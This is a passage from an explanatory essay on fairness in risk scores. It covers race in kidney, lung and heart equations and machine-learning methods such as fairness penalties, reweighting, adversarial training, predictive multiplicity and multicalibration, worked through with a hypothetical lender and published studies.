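| 2021, with cystatin C added | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 91% | 91% |

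Like the lender's group-blind average, the refitted equation gives estimates that are too high for one group and too low for the other. When the researchers varied the share of Black participants in the data used to fit the equation, the size of each group's error changed but the gap between the groups did not.

Whether the refitted equation is fairer depends on the measure. The gap in median error between Black participants and others grew from 3.2 to 7.6, but the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value became almost equal for the two groups. The share of people placed in the correct stage of kidney function fell slightly, from 63% to 62% for Black participants and from 69% to 67% for others.

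Underestimating a patient's kidney function can lead to earlier treatment, but also to a false diagnosis or to a doctor withholding drugs that are unsafe for weak kidneys. Overestimating it can delay a diagnosis or expose the patient to those drugs. A joint task force of two American kidney organisations nevertheless recommended that every US laboratory adopt the refitted equation immediately, as *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts.

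Adding cystatin C improved accuracy more than keeping or removing race. It reduced the gap in median error between the groups to 3.0, about the same as with race included, and brought more estimates within 30% of the measured value in both groups. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study in England, found the 2021 creatinine equation less accurate for Black than for White patients, but found no such difference for equations with cystatin C. Dropping the multiplier from the older equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy for Black patients there, so an adjustment based largely on American data may not suit other countries.

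The average error of kidney function estimates that use cystatin C is still uncertain for Black Americans. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* combined results for equations that use both creatinine and cystatin C. The estimates averaged 1.8 too high for both Black participants and others, but the margin of error for Black participants ran from 6.1 too high to 2.6 too low.

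### The lung equations

A lung test compares the air a person can blow out with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Equations published in 2012 also used race and predicted lower amounts for Black patients. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended replacing them with race-neutral equations called GLI-Global, which give four racial groups equal weight.

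Suppose the old equations predict 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.5 for a Black man of the same age and height, and each man exhales 3.0. The White man's result is 75% of his predicted value and the Black man's is 86%. If the new equations predict 3.8 litres for both men, each result is 79%. With 80% as the lower limit of normal, the Black man's result changes from normal to impaired.

Removing race from the expected value makes the final scores differ more by race. Scores from the old equations roughly met demographic parity. With the new equations, Black patients score lower on average, but a given score predicts more similar survival across races. Adibi and Sadatsafavi think this suits medical care but may be unfair in hiring. In 1978, American regulators required a race adjustment in tests of cotton workers to protect Black applicants from discrimination.

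In the United States, the switch could change the classification of breathing impairment for 12.5 million of the 249 million people who can complete the test properly, or about 5%. Findings of nonobstructive impairment, which often lead to more tests, would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. About 754,000 Black adults could lose eligibility for firefighting jobs, while 1.27 million White adults could gain it, though most of them will never apply. Disability payments could rise by $1.1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans.

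The new equations are more likely to change results for people who already need a lung test. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that they increased the recorded severity for 22.8% of the Black patients studied and reduced it for 19.3% of the White patients.

Yet the old and new scores predict symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths almost equally well; their AUCs differ by at most about 0.01. AUC averages over every possible cut-off, but a diagnosis or a pension depends on a single one. At the usual cut-off, the new equations identify more Black patients who go on to have health problems and also more who don't. About 95% of people get the same result, as in the study by Coots and colleagues. But when a cut-off decides a job or a pension, people near it aren't indifferent to which side they fall on, so a changed result can matter much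 more.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi also doubt that AUC can show which equation is right. They tested an absurd equation that set the same expected amount of air for everybody, regardless of age or height. Among people with or at risk of lung disease, it predicted death within ten years with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for GLI-Global and 0.60 for the race-specific equations. It presumably did well because lung volume falls with age while the risk of death rises.

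The main difficulty is deciding what lung function counts as healthy. If Black Americans have lower lung function partly because of pollution or dangerous work, a race-specific equation treats some of that damage as normal. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* warns that such equations may hide emphysema and the severity of other lung disease in Black patients. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that using the race-neutral equation, GLI-Global, amounts to assuming that social and environmental harms caused 62% of the gap between Black and White adults. Their own earlier estimate was 26%. If the lower figure is right, GLI-Global labels some healthy Black people as impaired. That figure could be too low, however, because such estimates can count only the harms that researchers recorded.

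### The PREVENT heart equations

In March 2026, new American guidelines adopted PREVENT, which leaves out race, in place of the race-aware heart equations that Coots and colleagues had studied. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026) recommends PREVENT for adults aged 30 to 79 without known cardiovascular disease. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, describe PREVENT's estimates as more accurate and up to date.

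The new equations also give risk estimates about 40% to 50% lower than the old ones did, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026). Doctors now consider cholesterol-lowering drugs for adults whose ten-year risk is at least 3%, which covers about as many people as a cut-off of 5% did with the old equations.

*PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (Gauen, Petito and colleagues, 2026) tested the equations by race in 161,202 people aged 30 to 39 in a Californian health system. Over ten years, 1.4% of Black adults developed cardiovascular disease, compared with 0.6% to 0.7% in the other groups. The equations predicted only 54% of the risk observed among Black adults, but 96% to 107% in the other groups. They ranked people by risk about equally well in every group, so the main problem was calibration.

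PREVENT has an optional version that adds a measure of deprivation in the patient's neighbourhood. Adding this measure did not improve the results, which suggests that neighbourhood data cannot simply replace race.

Few people in their thirties have a risk near 3%, so the error would probably change few prescriptions at that age. But if the same ratio held at higher risks, a Black patient with an estimate of 2% would have a true risk of 3.7% and would miss a discussion about treatment. The size of the error is uncertain because the researchers excluded the three-quarters of otherwise eligible members aged 20 to 39 whose test results were missing or out of range. Members with complete tests may have been less healthy than the rest.

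A study of 406,230 adults in Duke University's health system also found that PREVENT ranked patients well but was less well calibrated for disadvantaged groups (*PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data*, AJMC, 2026). The researchers advise health systems to check the scores in each subgroup and consider recalibrating them before using fixed cut-offs. Recalibrating separately by race would bring race back into the score.

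### The dispute over race in clinical scores

In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the physician LaShyra Nolen welcomes the new equations that leave out race. She argues that race is a social category with no scientific basis, and describes having to ask or guess a patient's race to complete a heart assessment. She writes that the old kidney equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed specialist care and transplants.

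Nolen also suggests that the science became more accurate once race was removed, which the evidence only partly supports. Newer data could explain much of the improvement in the heart equations, since PREVENT used data on about 6 million people, while the old equations relied on studies that enrolled people between 1968 and 1990. In the kidney study, the clearest gain came from measuring cystatin C.

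The argument that race terms build past inequality into a score is strongest for the lung equations, which define what is normal, and weaker for scores that forecast disease. If discrimination has raised a patient's risk of a heart attack, the patient still needs treatment for that higher risk, and may not get it if the score ignores the risk. But a forecast can also reflect inequality if doctors miss a disease more often in one group. Coots and colleagues warn that a race-aware score may then make the error worse, because it is fitted to data that lack those diagnoses.

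The economist Charles Manski defends the use of race from the patient's point of view in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022). If race helps predict an illness, a doctor who knows the patient's race can expect to choose treatment at least as well as one who doesn't. This argument is strong for a single patient with an accurate score, but it leaves out wider harms, such as encouraging doctors to think of races as biologically different. Coots and colleagues also show that the benefit to the patient is often small.

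Another reason to keep race is that it can correct for differences in data quality (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024). Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are equally healthy. In each, 200 people have a family history of a certain cancer and a 20% risk of getting it, and the other 800 have a 4% risk. The records are complete for group A but omit half the family histories in group B.

| People with no recorded family history | Number | Get the cancer | Risk |
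| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 800 | 32 | 4.0% |
| Group B | 900 | 52 | 5.8% |
| Both | 1,700 | 84 | 4.9% |

With a cut-off of 5%, a group-blind score would screen none of these people. A group-aware score would screen the 900 in B, including the 100 whose family history is missing from their records. Group membership here indicates only how far to trust the record, not anything about a person's biology. Completing the records would be better still, because 800 of the 900 don't need the extra screening.

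Patients seem more willing than many specialists to accept race in medical scores. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 75% were comfortable with using race or ethnicity, but only 47% with using a postcode. In a survey of 66 American lung specialists, 64% recommended race-averaged equations and 9% race-specific ones. Yet between 22% and 43% of the international respondents, depending on the equation, did not see themselves in any of the available racial categories, and a group-aware score can't be accurate about people it puts in the wrong group.

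## Training a model with a fairness penalty

A developer who wants a group-blind score but also a smaller gap between the groups can build the second aim into the training. A model learns by repeatedly adjusting its settings to reduce a loss, which measures how badly it predicts past cases. The developer adds a second term:

training objective = prediction loss + λ × disparity

The number λ (lambda) sets how much extra prediction loss the developer will accept for a smaller disparity. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes a common version. It measures loss with cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened, and measures disparity as the difference between the groups' average scores. The developer needs to know people's groups during training, but the finished model can score people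 without that information.

### What changes as λ grows

Suppose the hypothetical lender uses the Brier score as its loss and the squared difference between the groups' average scores as its disparity. Its files show only whether an applicant's record is strong or weak, so a group-blind model has two scores to set, one for strong records and one for weak records.

| λ | Strong record | Weak record | Gap between averages | Brier score |
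| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.212 |
| Very large | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.242 |

The gap between the groups is always 0.3 times the difference between the two scores, so the model can narrow the gap only by bringing the scores closer together. In the end, everyone's score is the overall base rate.

The group-aware correction that moves each group's scores by 0.09 equalises the averages with a Brier score of only 0.168. A group-blind model can imitate this if its inputs include a proxy, a feature that partly reveals a person's group. Suppose the files also record which side of a river applicants live on. In A, 80% live north of it, and in B, 80% live south, whatever their records. Among people with the same record, the side makes no difference to repayment. With a very large λ, the model now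 gives these scores:

| Record | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The group averages are equal and the Brier score is 0.180, but two people with the same chance of repaying get different scores because of where they live.

The effect of a given λ is hard to predict because it depends on the data. Wu and colleagues propose setting a tolerance instead. The developer minimises a weighted sum of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a few percentage points of each other. To choose the weights, the developer must also state how bad each kind of error is.

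### Reweighting and adversarial training

Reweighting keeps the same loss but counts some past cases more than others. To give both groups a weighted repayment rate of 41% in its training data, the lender would count each repayer in B as 1.28 people and each defaulter as 0.87. In A, the weights would be 0.82 and 1.18. If the model uses only the applicants' records, the scores become 0.78 for strong records and 0.22 for weak ones. The gap between the groups' average scores falls only from 0.18 to 0.17, because B still has more people with weak records.

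In adversarial training, the developer trains a second model, the adversary, to guess each person's group from their score. The scoring model then minimises

prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

so its own objective improves when the adversary guesses badly. If no adversary can beat chance, the scores contain no information about group, which amounts to demographic parity.

### Reordering people within a group

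Using proxies for group membership can misrank people within their own group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated an employer that had chosen among 2,000 job candidates purely on experience. Women averaged 5 years and men 11, so the employer had hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring, though women's hair was longer on average. A group-blind model trained to equalise hiring rates nearly succeeded by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them hired.

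The same thing happens to the lender if it must make 70 loans, 35 in each group, without using group membership in its rule. The most accurate rule approves everyone in the south with a strong record. It uses a lottery to approve 56% of people in the north with a strong record and 26% of people in the south with a weak record.

| Expected loans | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong, south | 10 of 10 | 16 of 16 |
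| Strong, north | 22.4 of 40 | 2.2 of 4 |
| Weak, south | 2.6 of 10 | 16.8 of 64 |
| Weak, north | 0 of 40 | 0 of 16 |

About 44 borrowers repay, compared with 47 under separate cut-offs. The lender refuses about two strong applicants in group B, whom separate cut-offs would have approved, and lends to 17 weak applicants from the same group. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that, at any given pair of selection rates, no group-blind rule can be more accurate than taking the best candidates from each group.

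They also used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Admission rates for men and women were almost equal, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The rest of each file predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the correction changed 43 applicants from admit to reject, including 5 women whose files resembled men's. It raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to 77.6%, the most it could achieve. Separate cut-offs for men and women reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with less than one percentage point of accuracy lost.

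A model trained with a fairness penalty can discourage the changes its developers want. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) observes that it would favour applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human–computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A woman who entered machine learning would be at a disadvantage for doing so.

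Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, measured how much reordering happens in practice. They compared rankings before and after correction with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

On five datasets, adversarial training produced values between 0.68 and 0.95 within groups, meaning it reversed 3% to 16% of pairs. Other methods did much worse at their default settings. The representations of Zemel and colleagues left two datasets in an order almost unrelated to the original, and another method nearly reversed the ranking of law students. Some reordering might have happened without any correction, since retraining a neural network from a different random start also changes its scores.

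The new order within a group can be more accurate than the old one or less. On the income data, adversarial training raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.83 among women and from 0.83 to 0.84 among men, while on COMPAS it lowered the AUC slightly in both groups. Goethals and colleagues prove that reordering makes sense only if past bias distorted the order within a group. If bias lowered every woman's score by 10%, the order among women is still right and separate cut-offs are enough, but if employers penalised mothers more than other women, the order needs correcting. A penalty on the gap between men and women, however, contains no information about which women employers underrated, so it could easily move the wrong women.

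### Closing the gap by levelling down

Training can reduce a penalty on the gap between groups equally well by improving results for the worse-off group or by worsening them for the better-off group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls the second outcome levelling down when the loss to one group isn't needed to help the other.

The lender's records-only model is an extreme case. Once λ passes about 8.4, the score for a strong record drops below 0.5. If the lender keeps its cut-off at 0.5, it then approves nobody, so the selection rates are equal at zero and the 20 strong applicants in B lose their loans too.

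Levelling down is common because developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets a fairness target. Changing the least certain decisions, which occur in every group, reduces accuracy the least. So the model approves a few more doubtful cases in one group and refuses a few more in the other. In cancer screening, such a model would miss cancers in the better-served group that it would otherwise have found.

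Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard example from the Fairlearn package on income data, with slightly more complex models. Whether they equalised selection rates, true positive rates or true negative rates, one group's rate rose and the other's fell. Reweighting in AI Fairness 360 had the same effect. They also cite a study by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group. The gap alone doesn't show whether rates rose or fell, so developers need to publish each group's rate.

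They argue that levelling down is avoidable. A developer can require every group's rate to reach a minimum instead of penalising the gap between groups, so that lowering a group's rate gains nothing. On the income data, they raised women's selection rate to match men's without changing the men's. For the same level of equality, accuracy is usually lower than with a gap penalty, because more confident predictions have to be changed.

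How serious that tradeoff is depends on how much harm a wrong approval does. To raise B's true positive rate from 50% to A's 80%, the lender would have to approve 48 of B's weak applicants as well as all the strong ones. About 10 of the 48 would repay and 38 would default, which would harm many borrowers as well as the lender. But if the model were choosing patients for cancer scans, 48 extra scans would find about 10 more cancers, which might well be worthwhile.

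Minimum rates also can't remove competition for a fixed number of places. If the lender can afford only 70 loans, approving more people in B means approving fewer in A. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept losses to one group that are necessary to help another, and they accept that levelling down can sometimes be a useful protest. For example, an American county suspended all marriage licences until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could similarly withhold a model's full accuracy until it worked acceptably for everyone, but automatic penalties aren't part of such a strategy.

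### Equally good models that disagree about a person

Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order in which the model sees past cases. Two runs can produce models with the same accuracy and the same group gap that make opposite decisions about one applicant. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, measure it in two ways. One is the standard deviation of each person's score across the models. The other is ambiguity:

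ambiguity = people about whom at least two models disagree / all people

Before any correction, the lender uses a single cut-off, so models cannot disagree about whom to approve. With equal selection rates and 70 loans, the lender has to refuse 15 of A's 50 strong applicants and approve 15 of B's 80 weak ones. Two models that choose entirely different people for these changes disagree about 60 of the 200 applicants, an ambiguity of 30%. Six models could disagree about 130. Adding models can never lower ambiguity, so comparisons of ambiguity are meaningful only between sets with the same number of models.

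Equal accuracy across groups doesn't limit how much models disagree about individuals. If ten models were each wrong about a different tenth of every group, all ten would be 90% accurate for every group, yet every person would get conflicting predictions. A fairness limit can even create ambiguity where there was none. In an example from Long and colleagues, one cut-off is the most accurate, but its error rates differ too much between groups. Ruling it out leaves two equally accurate cut-offs, and people who fall between them get a different decision depending on which one the developer picks.

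The main experiment used 50,000 records from a Brazilian college entrance exam to predict whether students would score well in humanities. The researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random starting points, then corrected each one for fairness. The corrections did very well on the usual measures, reducing the average gap in error rates between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04 while lowering accuracy only from 67% to 66%. But with two of the corrections, scores became much less stable across the ten models for the half of students whose scores varied most, and more stable for the rest. In another test on student performance, the corrected models gave consistent predictions for about half the students, but for 20% the prediction was close to a coin flip.

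The increase isn't inevitable. One correction method produced models that agreed on about 90% of the Brazilian students. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a study of 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons, Singh and Castillo (2026) also found much more agreement than the theoretical worst case. Their models had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates. All were simple points systems in which a worse record could never lower the predicted risk. These restrictions probably left less room for disagreement than there was among the flexible models in the Brazilian experiment.

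It also matters whom the arbitrariness affects. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) notes that if women's loan decisions changed between models more often than men's, that would be unfair to women as a group. The paper also raises the question of whether disagreement between models does much harm when it affects only people whose outcomes are very uncertain anyway.

Measured gaps between groups also vary from one training run to the next. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research by Ganesh and colleagues that found substantial variation and traced it to randomness in training. A developer could therefore train a model many times and publish the run that happens to look fairest.

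### Averaging the models

Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of several models, known as an ensemble. If each average uses m independently trained models with equal weights, the chance that two averages differ by at least ν for a given person is no more than

4 × e^(−ν²m/2)

The guarantee is loose, requiring 877 models to ensure that two averages differ by less than 0.1 at least 95% of the time. In practice, 30 models made scores on the Brazilian data as stable as they were before the correction, and 17 were enough on the American school data. The gaps between groups remained small.

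However, averaging fair models doesn't always produce a fair one, as Long and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the lender averages the decisions of many models that each approve 35 people per group, choosing at random among those with the same record. Strong applicants in A get an average of 0.7 and weak applicants in B about 0.19. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender again approves only the strong applicants, 50 in A and 20 in B, so the original gap returns. Anyone who uses an ensemble should therefore measure the ensemble's own group gap.

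Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, so nobody is worse off because of the choice of model. But this rule must miss at least as many future reoffenders as any single model in the set. That is a serious drawback in Catalonia, where an outside audit had already found that the existing tool missed too many. A lender with a fixed number of loans couldn't use the equivalent rule, because more applicants might qualify under at least one model than it has loans to give.

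### Adding a penalty for treating similar people differently

Some methods add a third term to the objective to protect individuals. Benítez-Peña and colleagues write the combined form as

prediction loss + λ₁ × group disparity + λ₂ × individual inconsistency

A typical measure of inconsistency adds up the differences in score between pairs of people, giving the most weight to the most similar pairs. This is a softer version of the Lipschitz condition, since violations are allowed but add to the penalty.

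If the lender's measure of similarity counted only repayment records, a large λ₂ would remove the difference between north and south. But the model would then be back to two scores, one for strong applicants and one for weak, and could close the group gap only by moving those scores closer together. The extra term prevents the arbitrary use of proxies and makes the remaining conflict visible without resolving it.

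Other versions penalise the model when switching a person's group changes their result, or combine an individual-fairness term with an adversary. Benítez-Peña and colleagues report that some settings improve both kinds of fairness. Most of the studies they reviewed relied on the same few datasets, especially incomes, COMPAS and German loans, and only 56% of the methods had public code. They also found little guidance on how to choose the λs, so a lender would have to try many settings and decide how much inconsistency between similar applicants to accept for a smaller group gap.

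## Making scores accurate for more groups

Some groups do badly because their members' scores are wrong. The developer may have overlooked a subgroup, had poor data about it or chosen the wrong outcome to predict. Correcting these mistakes can help the group and make individual scores more accurate, whereas penalties, lotteries and separate cut-offs usually reduce accuracy because they move scores or decisions away from the best available predictions.

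### Multicalibration

Hu's example of steady jobs showed that a score of 0.2 can be right for low scorers in B as a whole and wrong for both halves of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this with multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated in every group on a long list of overlapping groups:

|P(y = 1 | s, S) − s| ≤ α, for every group S on the list and every score s

Here α is the largest error allowed. The list might include every group defined by up to four recorded characteristics, such as women under 30 who rent and have steady jobs. The definition exempts a small share of each group, because some scores are too rare to check.

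The method can start from any score. It looks for a group and a score level where the average outcome differs from the score by more than α, shifts the scores of people in that group at that level by the difference, and repeats until no such gaps remain. A developer can save each shift as a rule and score new people by applying the rules in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

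Suppose the lender adds job records and checks four groups: A, B, people with steady jobs and people without. Half the low scorers in both A and B have steady jobs. In A, low scorers repay at the same rate with or without a steady job, while in B the rates are 30% with one and 10% without, as before. A and B pass the first check because 20% of low scorers in each repay. But 17 of the 65 low scorers with steady jobs repay, so the lender raises their scores to 0.26. Only 9 of the 65 without steady jobs repay, so it lowers their scores to 0.14.

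| Low scorers | Repay | Original score | After round 1 | After round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, steady job | 5 of 25 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| A, no steady job | 5 of 25 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| B, steady job | 12 of 40 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| B, no steady job | 4 of 40 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Brier score, all 200 applicants | | 0.1600 | 0.1575 | 0.1560 |

The first round makes the previously correct scores in A wrong. The second round corrects the scores in both groups, because people who now score 0.26 repay 20% of the time in A and 30% in B.

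The Brier score falls in each round because each shift removes miscalibration, one of its components. Moving n people from a score s to their actual repayment rate r lowers the sum of their squared errors by n × (r − s)². The method must eventually stop because the Brier score can't fall below zero. If every shift moves at least 1% of people by at least 0.05, each one lowers the Brier score by at least 0.000025, so a Brier score that starts at 0.16 allows at most 6,400 shifts.

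The argument assumes that the lender knows the true rates. In practice, the lender estimates them from past cases, and a bad estimate can move scores the wrong way. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' formal guarantee is therefore weaker, allowing the squared error to rise by up to 6α, which is 0.06 when α is 0.01. This worst-case increase is large compared with a Brier score of 0.16.

### Between groups and individuals

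If the list contains only A and B, multicalibration is the same as calibration within groups. If it contains every possible set of people, the score must match each person's true risk, which nobody can learn from a sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues choose a list between these extremes, containing only groups that a scorer could identify from the files with limited computation.

They imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then finds a set of people who did better than their scores predicted. These people may have been overlooked or just lucky. On this approach, the scorer is at fault only if it could have identified them in advance. The 26 low scorers who repay have no complaint as a set, because only their repayment sets them apart from the other low scorers. The 40 people in B with steady jobs do have a complaint if the lender had their job records.

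None of this guarantees equal scores or equal error rates. After both rounds the average score is still 0.50 in A and 0.32 in B, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the lender makes the same 70 loans. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend unequal error rates with the example of a forecast that gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city 20%, and is right about both. The mayor of the wetter city could complain that its sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than equally sunny days in the other city, but nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny.

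More accurate scores can change who gets a loan. Suppose the lender gains 3 units on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default, so it does best by approving people with scores above 0.25. With the original scores, it approves 50 people in A and 20 in B. With the corrected scores, it also approves the 40 people in B with steady jobs. Of these, 12 repay and 28 default, which earns the lender 8 units. If having a steady job had predicted repayment only in A, the same method would have widened the gap in approvals.

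A lender that also wants equal approval or error rates can add that requirement after training the score, but doing so brings back the usual conflict with accuracy. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) adds the requirement by lightly adjusting the decisions, without retraining the score. The method worked on Pennsylvania census data even with an ordinary score, without multicalibration.

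### How much data it takes

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of past cases needed grows at most in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding groups to the list is cheap by this formula. Precision isn't, because halving α multiplies the requirement by about 45. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8.

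A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that each group's average score match its average outcome. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that multiaccuracy needs far less data, since halving α only quadruples the number of cases. But it misses serious errors. In the earlier variation, strong applicants repay 90% of the time in A and 55% in B, while weak ones repay 10% and 26%. The average scores are right in both groups, so the lender's scores satisfy multiaccuracy even though every score is wrong.

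Gopalan and colleagues propose conditions between the two. The simplest also requires that, when each person's error, y − s, is multiplied by their score, the products sum to roughly zero in each group. In the example they sum to 3 in A and −3 in B, so the lender fails this condition. The negative sum shows that the scores in B are overconfident, meaning more extreme than the files can support.

### Searching for the groups a score gets wrong

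Someone still has to decide which groups to check. A model can pass checks on a few broad groups while treating the subgroups within them unequally, which *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) calls fairness gerrymandering. In the paper's example, a model approves all Black men and White women and refuses all Black women and White men. If the four groups are the same size, the model approves half of each race and half of each sex, so it passes separate checks for race and sex.

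Twenty yes-or-no characteristics can define more than a million groups, so checking combinations is a huge task. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard even for simple kinds of group, so no fast method is likely to work every time. Ordinary learning methods often work anyway. On data about crime in US communities with 18 protected characteristics, Kearns and colleagues' method roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large family of groups and still made useful predictions. It equalises error rates instead of calibrating scores, so it can conflict with accuracy in a way that multicalibration doesn't.

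Doctors may want to know which patients a score is less accurate for before anyone corrects it. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) uses a decision tree to find them. At each step, the tree splits patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence that the gap between predicted and actual risk varies. It stops when chance could explain the remaining variation. Neher and Wolfson applied this method to six models of the risk of death after a heart attack. Performance consistently varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure, so an audit by race and sex would have missed three of the four characteristics.

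### Does it help in practice?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran multicalibration methods more than 45,000 times on nine datasets (*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, 2024). They measured the largest calibration error among 10 to 20 groups. For simple neural networks trained on tables of personal data, such as incomes or credit card defaults, the methods usually reduced this error by 0.01 or less, because the models were already close to multicalibrated.

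Correcting the scores sometimes made them worse. On data about medical visits, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method raised a neural network's worst error from 0.086 to 0.104 and lowered its accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. On mortgage data, the methods reduced the worst error by 0.03 to 0.07 but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Multicalibration requires past cases that the model wasn't trained on. Holding back 40% of the mortgage data for this purpose gave the best result for the worst-off group, but holding back only 10% gave the most accurate model.

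Gains were larger for models that process images or text. The worst error fell in five of six cases, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects tumours in tissue samples. But standard recalibration, which applies one curve to all scores, could do as well or better. For a model that detects abusive comments, it reduced the worst error from 0.060 to 0.032, while multicalibration reduced it to 0.043. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also found that some models had little error left to correct, although further correction generally helped.

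Meta, the owner of Facebook, has reported a much more favourable experience. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the company uses on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. Meta's engineers struggled to define the groups they wanted to protect, so the method needs only a list of characteristics. Decision trees find the combinations of characteristics for which scores are wrong, and the method stops when another round would increase the error on cases kept out of training.

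In live tests on 27 models, the new scores did significantly better than standard recalibration on 24. In a separate comparison on 120 models, the method reduced overall calibration error for 86% and improved the ranking of cases for 77%. But some models got worse, and in a later round of 65, calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues checked a sample of the failures from the first round and traced most to engineers' mistakes, such as training and testing a model on different populations.

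Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding that standard recalibration is often competitive. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. On public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 3% with 11,000 people, 4% with 30,000 and 93% with 3.2 million. Tax and colleagues also measured the strength of the evidence that some group's scores are wrong, which grows with the size of the dataset, while Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the error.

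A bank with 30,000 past loans should therefore expect a smaller improvement than Meta got. The published results from Meta's live models show that the method is practical at scale. They cover accuracy and overall calibration but not errors by race or sex, so they don't show how much any disadvantaged group gained.

### Better data about poorly predicted groups

Multicalibration has two limits that need different remedies. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little protection if a group has few past cases, or if the records are too thin to identify its qualified members.

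Suppose the lender estimates the repayment rate of strong applicants in B from n past cases, and the true rate is 80%. Chance errors in the estimate add 0.16/n to the average squared error for new such applicants. That is 0.008 with 20 cases and 0.0008 with 200, so after the first few hundred, further cases barely reduce the error. The remaining error of 0.16 comes from information missing from the files, and only better inputs can reduce it. Job records lowered the error for B's 80 low scorers from 0.16 to 0.15, while more cases with the old files could have lowered it by at most 0.002.

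Inputs can also be less reliable for one group. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* cites pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin and vary in accuracy between racial groups. Collecting more readings with the same device would repeat the error. If the readings were always too high by the same amount in one group, a group-aware score could subtract that amount. If they were noisier instead, the hospital would need a better device or another test, as it did with cystatin C for kidney function.

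### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* examined a score with a different fault, which was that it predicted the wrong thing. The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme of extra care.

| Average | White patients | Black patients |
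| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of care in a year | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of the score | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12% more, which works out to about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. A score that predicts cost well will therefore rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient. As a result, some Black patients scored below the programme's threshold even though they were just as ill as White patients who were in the programme.

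Removing this disparity would raise the share of patients receiving extra help who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Just retraining the score to predict illness might raise it by less, because the new score would also make mistakes.

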